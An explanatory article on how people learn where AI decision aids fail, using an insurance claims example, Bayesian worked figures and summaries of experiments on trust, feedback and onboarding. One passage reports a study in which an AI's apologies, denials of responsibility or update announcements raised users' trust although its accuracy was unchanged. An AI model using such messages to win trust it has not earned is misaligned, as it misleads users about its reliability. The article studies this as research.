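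Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, because the chatbot was usually accurate despite its strange errors. But they studied only one chatbot. If poor chatbots make strange errors more often than good ones, a parent comparing several has reason to take a strange error seriously.

### When a strong reaction is justified

Whether an error on an easy case deserves extra weight depends on whether the system, like people, makes more errors on hard cases. Suppose a claims handler thinks the AI is 80% likely to be a good system and 20% likely to be a poor one. If the AI makes more errors on claims that people find hard, a good system is right on 99.5% of easy claims and 90% of hard ones, and a poor system on 90% and 70%. If its errors are unrelated to how hard people find a claim, a good system is right on 95% of all claims and a poor one on 75%.

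Now the AI gets an easy claim wrong. If it finds the same claims hard as people do, a poor system makes this error 10% of the time and a good one 0.5%, so the error is 20 times as likely with a poor system. The odds in favour of a good system were 4 to 1. Dividing them by 20 gives 1 to 5, so the handler should now think it 83% likely that the system is poor. If the AI's errors are unrelated to what people find hard, the same error is only five times as likely with a poor system, and the chance that the system is poor rises to 56%. The table gives the accuracy the handler should expect.

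| | Before any error | After an error on an easy claim | After an error on a hard claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fails as people do: easy claims | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| AI fails as people do: hard claims | 86% | 73% | 81% |
| Errors unrelated to human difficulty: all claims | 91% | 84% | 84% |

In these examples, the handler should keep accepting the AI's recommendations on easy claims, even after one absurd error on such a claim. If the AI, like people, fails more often on hard claims, the handler should react strongly to that error and start overriding the AI on *hard* claims. If its errors are unrelated to difficulty, the handler should keep accepting all its recommendations. A handler who wrongly assumes that the AI fails as people do would override good recommendations on hard claims.

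ChatGPT's results on the mathematics problems match the last row of the table, but they come from a 2023 model, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't say they apply to newer systems. An insurer can find out which row applies to its own AI by comparing the AI's accuracy on claims that handlers find easy with its accuracy on claims they find hard.

A machine's error also deserves to be taken seriously because it may recur. Participants in most of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. If a user is right that the AI won't learn from an error, it will probably make the same error on the next similar case. A system that misreads one clinic's invoice layout may misread every invoice from that clinic. This is a reason for a claims handler to lower their trust in the system sharply for that clinic's invoices, and much less for printed claims in general.

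### Who should do which task

Human projection can also lead people to trust an AI too much. Someone who projects completely ranks all tasks on a single scale of difficulty and all workers, human or AI, on a single scale of ability. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person never settles on using the AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that would be best. If they give the AI only the hard tasks and see it do better than people, they conclude that it has more ability and give it the easy tasks too. If it does worse, they stop using it altogether and then see no outcomes that could change their mind, as in the hot stove effect.

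To test the prediction, the researchers had participants assign 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI. Half the problems were easy (people got 78% right) and half were hard (people got 23% right). The AI got 66% of each kind right. After each choice, participants saw whether the person or AI they had picked was right. At the end, they decided who should do ten new problems of each kind.

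| Who does the easy and hard problems | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI does both | 13.2 |
| People do both | 10.1 |
| AI does the easy ones, people the hard ones | 8.9 |

Some participants worked with an AI named Morgan, whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The others worked with a "black box", onto which the researchers expected people to project less. Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the box. The best division of work was chosen by 55% of people with Morgan and 73% with the box.

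Unlike the studies of algorithm aversion, this experiment lets people express a belief about where the AI fails. But the evidence for better decisions is thin. The difference between 55% and 73% is only just significant (p = 0.046), and an earlier sample of 309 people showed no such improvement, although fewer people in the black-box group gave the AI everything. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many people in the earlier sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later one. Even with Morgan, more than half of participants found the best division, which a person who projects completely would never settle on. And most of the participants who gave the AI both kinds of problem had made a fairly small mistake, which lost them 1.2 right answers out of 20, whereas refusing to use the AI at all would have lost them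 4.3.

### What people will pay for a tool that makes absurd errors

A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found little sign that errors on easy tasks are especially damaging. In it, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules made it best to bid what the chance was worth to them.

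The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). But participants who saw errors on easy diagrams lowered their ratings of how useful AI would be to them slightly more. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

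This null result does not necessarily contradict the mathematics experiment, because the effect of easy errors may be real but too small for Anthis and colleagues to have detected. Dreyfuss and Raux found a difference of about 5 percentage points between easy and hard failures. With a reward of 50 cents, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues had planned their sample to detect differences of about 5 cents.

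The bids also provide no evidence that people overreact to the number of errors. A tool that succeeds nine times out of ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, 20 cents more than one that succeeds five times out of ten, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Bids may have been low after a single error because participants had to write the description themselves and doubted they could. They had also seen a summary with the exact error rate, so they didn't have to rely on memory, and a vivid error was less likely to overshadow the successes.

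Average bids can't show where people expected the tool to fail. Of the eight new diagrams, two were easy, two were hard and four were in between. A participant who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which might leave the average unchanged. If many participants did this, the researchers would have found no difference even though people had learned where the errors were.

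### Early errors and late ones

Under the Beta–Bernoulli rule, a user with a prior of 0.90 and a prior strength of 10 who sees 19 successes and one failure ends up estimating that the system is right 93% of the time (28/30), whatever the order. A user who instead moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward each new outcome would end at 97% if the failure came first and 89% if it came last. If first impressions persist, an early failure should lower the final estimate more than a late one. An experiment that moves the same error from the start to the end could therefore distinguish the three accounts.

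In a study by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, participants supervised a technical process with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers varied how long people had worked with the aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they saw. Failures affected trust, and how carefully people checked the aid's advice, more strongly than correct recommendations did. This agrees with the unequal learning rates described earlier, but the result concerns trust in the aid as a whole and doesn't show whether people learned which faults it misdiagnosed.

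When users see outcomes only for the recommendations they accept, an early error can also start the hot stove effect. The new handler in the cost example would stop accepting printed claims if they overreacted even slightly to the first error.

### Confident errors

An error also stands out when the AI was sure of its answer. Anthis and colleagues cite work by Dhuliawala and others (2023) that traced how trust recovers after a system gives wrong advice on mathematics and trivia questions. To see how strongly a user should react to a confident error, suppose the AI could be either well calibrated or overconfident. If it is well calibrated, it is wrong on 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence and 40% of those it gives with 60% confidence. If it is overconfident, it is wrong on 25% and 50% of them, respectively.

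Suppose an error at 95% confidence is five times as likely from an overconfident AI as from a well-calibrated one. A user who thought there was a 20% chance that the AI was overconfident should raise that to 56% after seeing such an error. An error at 60% confidence is only 1.25 times as likely from the overconfident AI, so it should raise the chance to just 24%. Users can therefore reasonably react more strongly to a confident error and lower their trust mainly in other confident answers. After the error at 95% confidence, the expected accuracy of answers at that confidence falls from 91% to 84%, while that of answers at 60% confidence falls from 58% to 54%.

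### Recovery after errors

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports an experiment on how trust returns after a period when an AI is inaccurate. In the experiment, 300 people judged an AI's labels for pictures, half of them working with shapes and half with animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a cat or a triangle, so participants could see at once whether the AI was right. Others showed invented shapes or obscure animals. Participants received no feedback. The AI was accurate at first, then inaccurate, then accurate again.

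When the AI began to mislabel familiar pictures, people also became less willing to accept its labels for unfamiliar ones. The researchers point out that judging the AI this way works only if its accuracy is similar on both. A zoologist's assistant might confuse cats with dogs and still be excellent at identifying rare birds. The experiment shows that errors people notice can lead them to expect failures in cases they can't check, where there may be none.

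Before the AI became accurate again, some participants saw a message in which it apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. Others saw no message, and for them better accuracy restored only part of the lost trust. The update message worked best and raised trust above its starting level. The apology came next, then the promise, no message and the denial. The AI was equally accurate in every group, so the differences in trust came from the messages.

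If the AI's accuracy has only returned to its earlier level, news of an update is no reason to trust it more than before the errors. An apology contains no information about accuracy. None of the four kinds of message addressed which pictures the AI had got wrong, so participants whose trust recovered knew no more about where the AI was likely to fail next.

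## Arranging feedback so that users learn the right failures

Users can learn where an AI is likely to fail by seeing whether its recommendations were right. An organisation that provides this feedback has to decide which cases to check, when to show users the results, and whether to show them one at a time or as a tally for each type of case. It also has to decide what else to show, such as the AI's confidence or a description of where it tends to fail.

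### Which cases to check

Suppose the insurer asks a senior reviewer to check 40 claims, then shows a handler what the AI recommended on each and whether it was right. The handler has seen no outcomes before and keeps separate tallies for handwritten and printed claims, each starting from a prior of 0.90 with a strength of 10. The table gives the average results for three ways of choosing the claims.

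| How the insurer chooses the 40 claims | Handwritten claims | AI errors in the sample | Belief about handwritten claims | Belief about printed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 3.9% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 20 handwritten and 20 printed | 20 | 21% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 20 AI errors and 20 right answers | 11 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

After the random sample, the average belief about the AI's accuracy on handwritten claims is still above the break-even point of 80%, so a handler with that belief keeps accepting its recommendations on them. About 45% of handlers would see no failure on a handwritten claim, and only 17% would end up believing the accuracy is below 80%. When half of the sample is handwritten, about 87% would end up believing this. A random sample would need about 400 claims to include that many handwritten ones.

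The third method makes the AI look worse on both kinds of claim, although showing the handler so many errors may seem efficient. The handler's estimate of the AI's accuracy on printed claims falls to 73%, when the true figure is 98%, and the handler starts overriding everything. The insurer should therefore choose which claims to show by features the handler can see in advance, not by whether the AI was wrong.

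With the payoffs used so far, working out the right answer to a claim costs 4 cents, so checking 40 claims costs 160 cents. A handler who learns from those claims to override the AI on handwritten ones earns 20 cents more per 100 claims than one who accepts every recommendation. Checking the 40 claims therefore pays for itself after one handler has processed 800 claims, which takes 20 working days. If ten handlers study the same 40 claims, it pays for itself in two days.

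A handler who doesn't know that the insurer chose equal numbers of each kind of claim could think the AI is much worse than it is. The AI is wrong on 21% of the claims in that sample, compared with 3.9% of ordinary claims. Anthis and colleagues found that people bid less for an AI tool after seeing it make more errors. Handlers who keep a single tally for all claims would estimate the AI's accuracy at 0.81 on average, and about three in ten of them would fall below 0.80 and override every recommendation.

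The insurer should therefore tell handlers that it included extra handwritten claims on purpose. It can also do the correction for them, by weighting the error rate for each kind of claim by how common that kind is:

0.05 × (8 / 20) + 0.95 × (0.4 / 20) = 3.9%

Checking extra handwritten claims helps only if the insurer already suspects that handwriting is a problem. To find failure regions that nobody suspects, the insurer also needs to check some claims at random. If ten handlers each review 20 random claims a month, together they check 200 claims and find about eight errors, which was enough to rule out most coincidences in the earlier example. The random checks should include claims where the handler accepted the AI's recommendation and claims where the handler overrode it, so that handlers see outcomes for both.

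### When to show the results, and in what form

The insurer can use old claims for a review in which the handler decides each claim as if it were new and finds out at once whether the AI was right, with the claim still on the screen. This avoids the months of waiting that make outcomes hard to learn from. But the reviewer has to check the old claims, because the insurer may have recorded a wrong payment as correct if nobody complained.

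The recommendations should come from the current model, since those of an earlier version would teach handlers where that version failed. Handlers should also practice on claims that weren't in the model's training data. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), a model that predicted people's incomes was right for 90% of the people in its training data but only 80% of others. Users who practiced on the training data would have seen one error in ten instead of one in five.

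Claims handlers who see outcomes one at a time have to remember them, and a few striking errors can make them forget the rest. A tally such as "12 of 20 handwritten claims right, 20 of 20 printed claims right" removes that problem. It has to include the claims the AI got right, because a list of errors alone doesn't show how often the AI fails.

However, a tally shows only the categories that the organisation has thought of. In an earlier example, the AI was right on 80% of neat handwritten claims and 40% of messy ones. A tally for all handwritten claims would show 60% and hide the difference, while a handler who looked at the claims themselves might notice it. It therefore makes sense to show both, by letting the handler open the tally to see the claims behind it. This advice is based on psychological research on memory and small samples, not on a direct comparison of the two formats.

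### Evidence that feedback helps

Berger and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found ten with outcome feedback. Only three of those ten examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials and no practice.

Berger and colleagues compared how well people and AI performed together with how well the better of the two performed alone. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, using *Hedges' g*, so a negative value means that the team did worse. Feedback made the clearest difference where the AI also explained its answers.

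| Conditions with AI explanations | Number of results | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated difference between the two was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. The researchers found no sign that feedback mattered when the AI gave no explanations. They suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the answers were right. This is plausible, because a convincing explanation of a wrong answer is harmful if the user never learns the answer was wrong.

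These figures are only correlations, since none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen tasks that are easier to learn, or AI systems whose errors are easier to spot. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one other study characteristic, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. This makes some alternative explanations less likely but can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The feedback group also had only 24 results, so even its positive average could be due to chance.

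In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested the causal effect of feedback by randomly assigning it in two experiments with 800 and 711 participants. People estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would have a second date. They judged 12 couples on their own, then saw the AI's estimate for each and could revise theirs. Some participants then saw what had happened. Some also saw charts of the facts that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple.

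Feedback made people follow the AI more, by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It reduced their errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, where the difference could have been due to chance. Feedback didn't work better when people also saw explanations, as Berger and colleagues' analysis would suggest. A modest benefit from combining the two could have gone undetected, but the experiments don't support the idea that feedback and explanations only work together.

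Ahn and colleagues think accuracy improved so little because feedback also made people react more extremely. If a participant's first estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, a final estimate of 70% overshoots the AI, while 30% moves away from it. With feedback, the share of revisions that overshot rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away rose from 3% to 7%. But small overshoots went with smaller errors, and overshooting did harm only when people moved at least twice the distance between their first estimate and the AI's.

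These experiments give little evidence of whether people learned where the AI fails. The model was right about 79% of the time, so on the ten couples that counted, a participant would have seen about two errors. That is too few to reveal a pattern, and the researchers measured how closely people followed the AI in general.

### What to show with the outcomes

Behzad and colleagues asked 272 participants to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, first in ten practice cases and then in 40 cases for a bonus. All participants found out after each decision whether it was right, but the researchers varied what else they saw. Because there were only two possible answers, participants who saw the AI's suggestion could also tell whether it was right, even when they had overridden it.

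| What participants saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, and the AI's overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| The answer, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, its overall accuracy, and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Participants who saw only the AI's answers did no better than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every answer, despite seeing the outcomes of 50 cases. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. To calculate accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to separate the model's errors from its right answers. They then reported the model's accuracy for the group in which the tree placed each person.

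Participants were more willing to accept right answers when they saw either the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar people. The effect on wrong answers depended on whether the figure was low or high. The researchers had selected the errors so that half came with a low figure, which gave a useful warning, and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with participants who saw only the AI's answer, those who also saw its confidence had 39% lower odds of accepting an error with a low figure, but 2.8 times the odds of accepting one with a high figure. For those who saw its accuracy on similar people, the odds were 45% lower when the figure was low and 1.9 times as high when it was high. Behzad and colleagues suggest that accuracy on similar people helped participants judge the AI slightly better than confidence did, but the differences between the two groups were not significant.

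An accuracy figure can be correct for a group of claims and still mislead handlers about a particular claim. If the insurer tells handlers that the AI is right on 98% of printed claims, they will be more likely to accept its errors on the other 2%. This tradeoff is reasonable if the figures are correct, because they also help handlers catch errors on handwritten claims. But if the AI gets worse at reading printed claims and nobody updates the figure, handlers will have good reason to accept answers they should check.

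### Practice on chosen examples

A user who practises on only a few cases can learn more if the organisation picks those cases carefully. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to pick them automatically. They assume that people start with some habit of accepting or overriding the AI, and that each lesson changes this habit only for cases similar to the one taught.

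1. For each past case, record whether it would have been better to use the AI's answer or the person's own.
2. For each possible example, calculate how far errors would fall if the user applied its lesson to all the cases within a certain degree of similarity.
3. Add the example with the largest improvement to the lessons, and repeat the calculation for a user who has already learned it.

At the insurer, a handler who accepts every AI recommendation would gain 200 cents per 1,000 claims by learning to override the AI on handwritten claims, but would lose 360 cents by learning to override it on printed dental claims. If the method counted money instead of errors, it would therefore choose a handwritten claim first, then look for a lesson about something else.

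The strict version of the method uses only groups of similar cases for which the same choice is best every time. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this version achieves at least 63% of the improvement possible with the same number of examples, if the model's assumptions about how people learn hold. It would leave out handwritten claims as a group, because the AI is right on 60% of them and wrong on the rest. A looser version allows some exceptions.

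To test the method, the researchers asked 150 crowd workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 worked through nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, saw the right answer and the AI's, and then saw two similar examples that called for opposite decisions, with a list of typical words. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words. In the test that followed, they couldn't see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so they had to rely on their rules.

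Half of the 50 people wrote the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were about the type of question, too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good only at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a second group, which practised on examples chosen by LIME, a standard explanation tool, only 14 of 50 wrote the right rules. The lessons therefore helped more people find the failure regions, but those regions were much simpler than those of most real systems.

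The benefit for performance was smaller. On a score that gives partial credit for partly correct answers, the group with chosen examples got 58 out of 100, the LIME group 53, and a third group without lessons 58. The third group had an advantage because it could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Within the first group, people who learned the right rules scored 63 and the others 54. Some of that gap may reflect effort or ability, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign who understood the lessons.

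### Telling users where the AI fails

Only half of these workers found the right rules, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues wrote the rules for them in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). They first recorded when people relied on the AI without guidance, and how accurate they were on their own. An algorithm then searched for regions where people would do better if they changed their habits. It ignored failure regions where people already overrode the AI, because a lesson there would waste time.

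An LLM described each region from 15 examples inside it and five outside. The algorithm then looked for cases that didn't fit the description and prompted the LLM to revise it. The LLM changed one description from "the highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather" to an uncongested highway at night, because the first version matched busy city streets too well. The LLM described a region of apple pictures as "fruit" when it was given only examples from inside the region, and as "apple" when it was also given examples from outside.

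Users then practised on one case from each region, saw whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule. They repeated the cases they had got wrong. When the task was to find traffic lights in blurred pictures of roads, this training improved accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. It had no effect when the task was to answer multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. On that task, people who received recommendations to use or ignore the AI, but no training, did worse.

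The traffic-light result shows that training with written rules can help, but not how much better such training is than ordinary practice with feedback, because the comparison group had no training. The rules may also be wrong. When the researchers planted artificial regions in three data sets, their algorithm scored between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The three other methods they tested scored no higher than 0.11. An organisation that generates rules this way should check each one on new cases before teaching it to users.

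An organisation can also tell users how accurate the AI is on particular kinds of case, without giving them any practice. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* reports tests of such descriptions with 225 people, who identified birds, satellite images or fake hotel reviews. In each task, the AI was right on 95% of 20 ordinary cases, 40% of one special group of five cases and 20% of another. Some participants saw a warning on cases from the special groups, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

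People who had the AI with warnings did better than people without AI on two of the three tasks. They did not do significantly better than people who had the same AI without warnings, so the overall gain from warnings over experience alone remains uncertain. On satellite images, people were already right about 90% of the time and had little to gain from the AI.

Even where accuracy improved, users didn't always correct the errors they had been warned about. Warned participants could tell two kinds of woodpecker apart, and they overrode the AI's mistakes on them more successfully than participants without warnings. But people who knew the AI was poor at judging short reviews still couldn't tell which ones were fake. Their accuracy on that task improved mainly because they followed the AI more on ordinary reviews than people without warnings did. The researchers think the AI seemed more reliable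 once people knew its errors fell into a few groups.

They advise developers to keep descriptions short, to say what the user should do, and to cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore frequent warnings. For the insurer, "Read the amount yourself on handwritten claims, because the AI gets 40% of them wrong" would be better than a table of 30 accuracy figures. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved people's performance with it in a task that required continuous control.

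### Signs that an arrangement is failing

An organisation can spot most problems by comparing which recommendations users accept and override on each type of case, and noting which outcomes those users see.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users override the AI on every type of case | They have seen a sample with many errors, or one striking error, and blame the whole system | Explain how the sample was drawn, and show right answers as well as errors for each type |
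| Acceptance rises or falls by the same amount on every type | Users keep a single tally, or haven't noticed which feature matters | Check more cases from the suspected region, and show them next to similar cases the AI gets right |
| Users see no outcomes for cases they overrode | The organisation checks only accepted recommendations | Check a random share of overridden cases and show the results to the people who decided them |
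| Users override the AI in the right places but get those cases wrong | They can't solve the cases themselves | Give them training, better information or a second reader |

Overriding the AI on every claim is sometimes right, so the organisation should look at the stakes first. Since the AI is right on 98% of printed claims, overriding it on all of them would make sense only if a wrongly accepted claim cost more than 196 cents, rather than the actual 16. If handlers treat every type of claim alike, the prediction test described earlier can show whether they haven't learned where the AI fails or aren't acting on what they know.

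Missing outcomes are often the easiest problem to fix. The handler who stopped accepting the AI's recommendations on dental claims after one early failure needed to see about six more outcomes to start accepting them again. If the insurer checks every dental claim on which this handler overrides the AI, the handler could see that many in less than two days.
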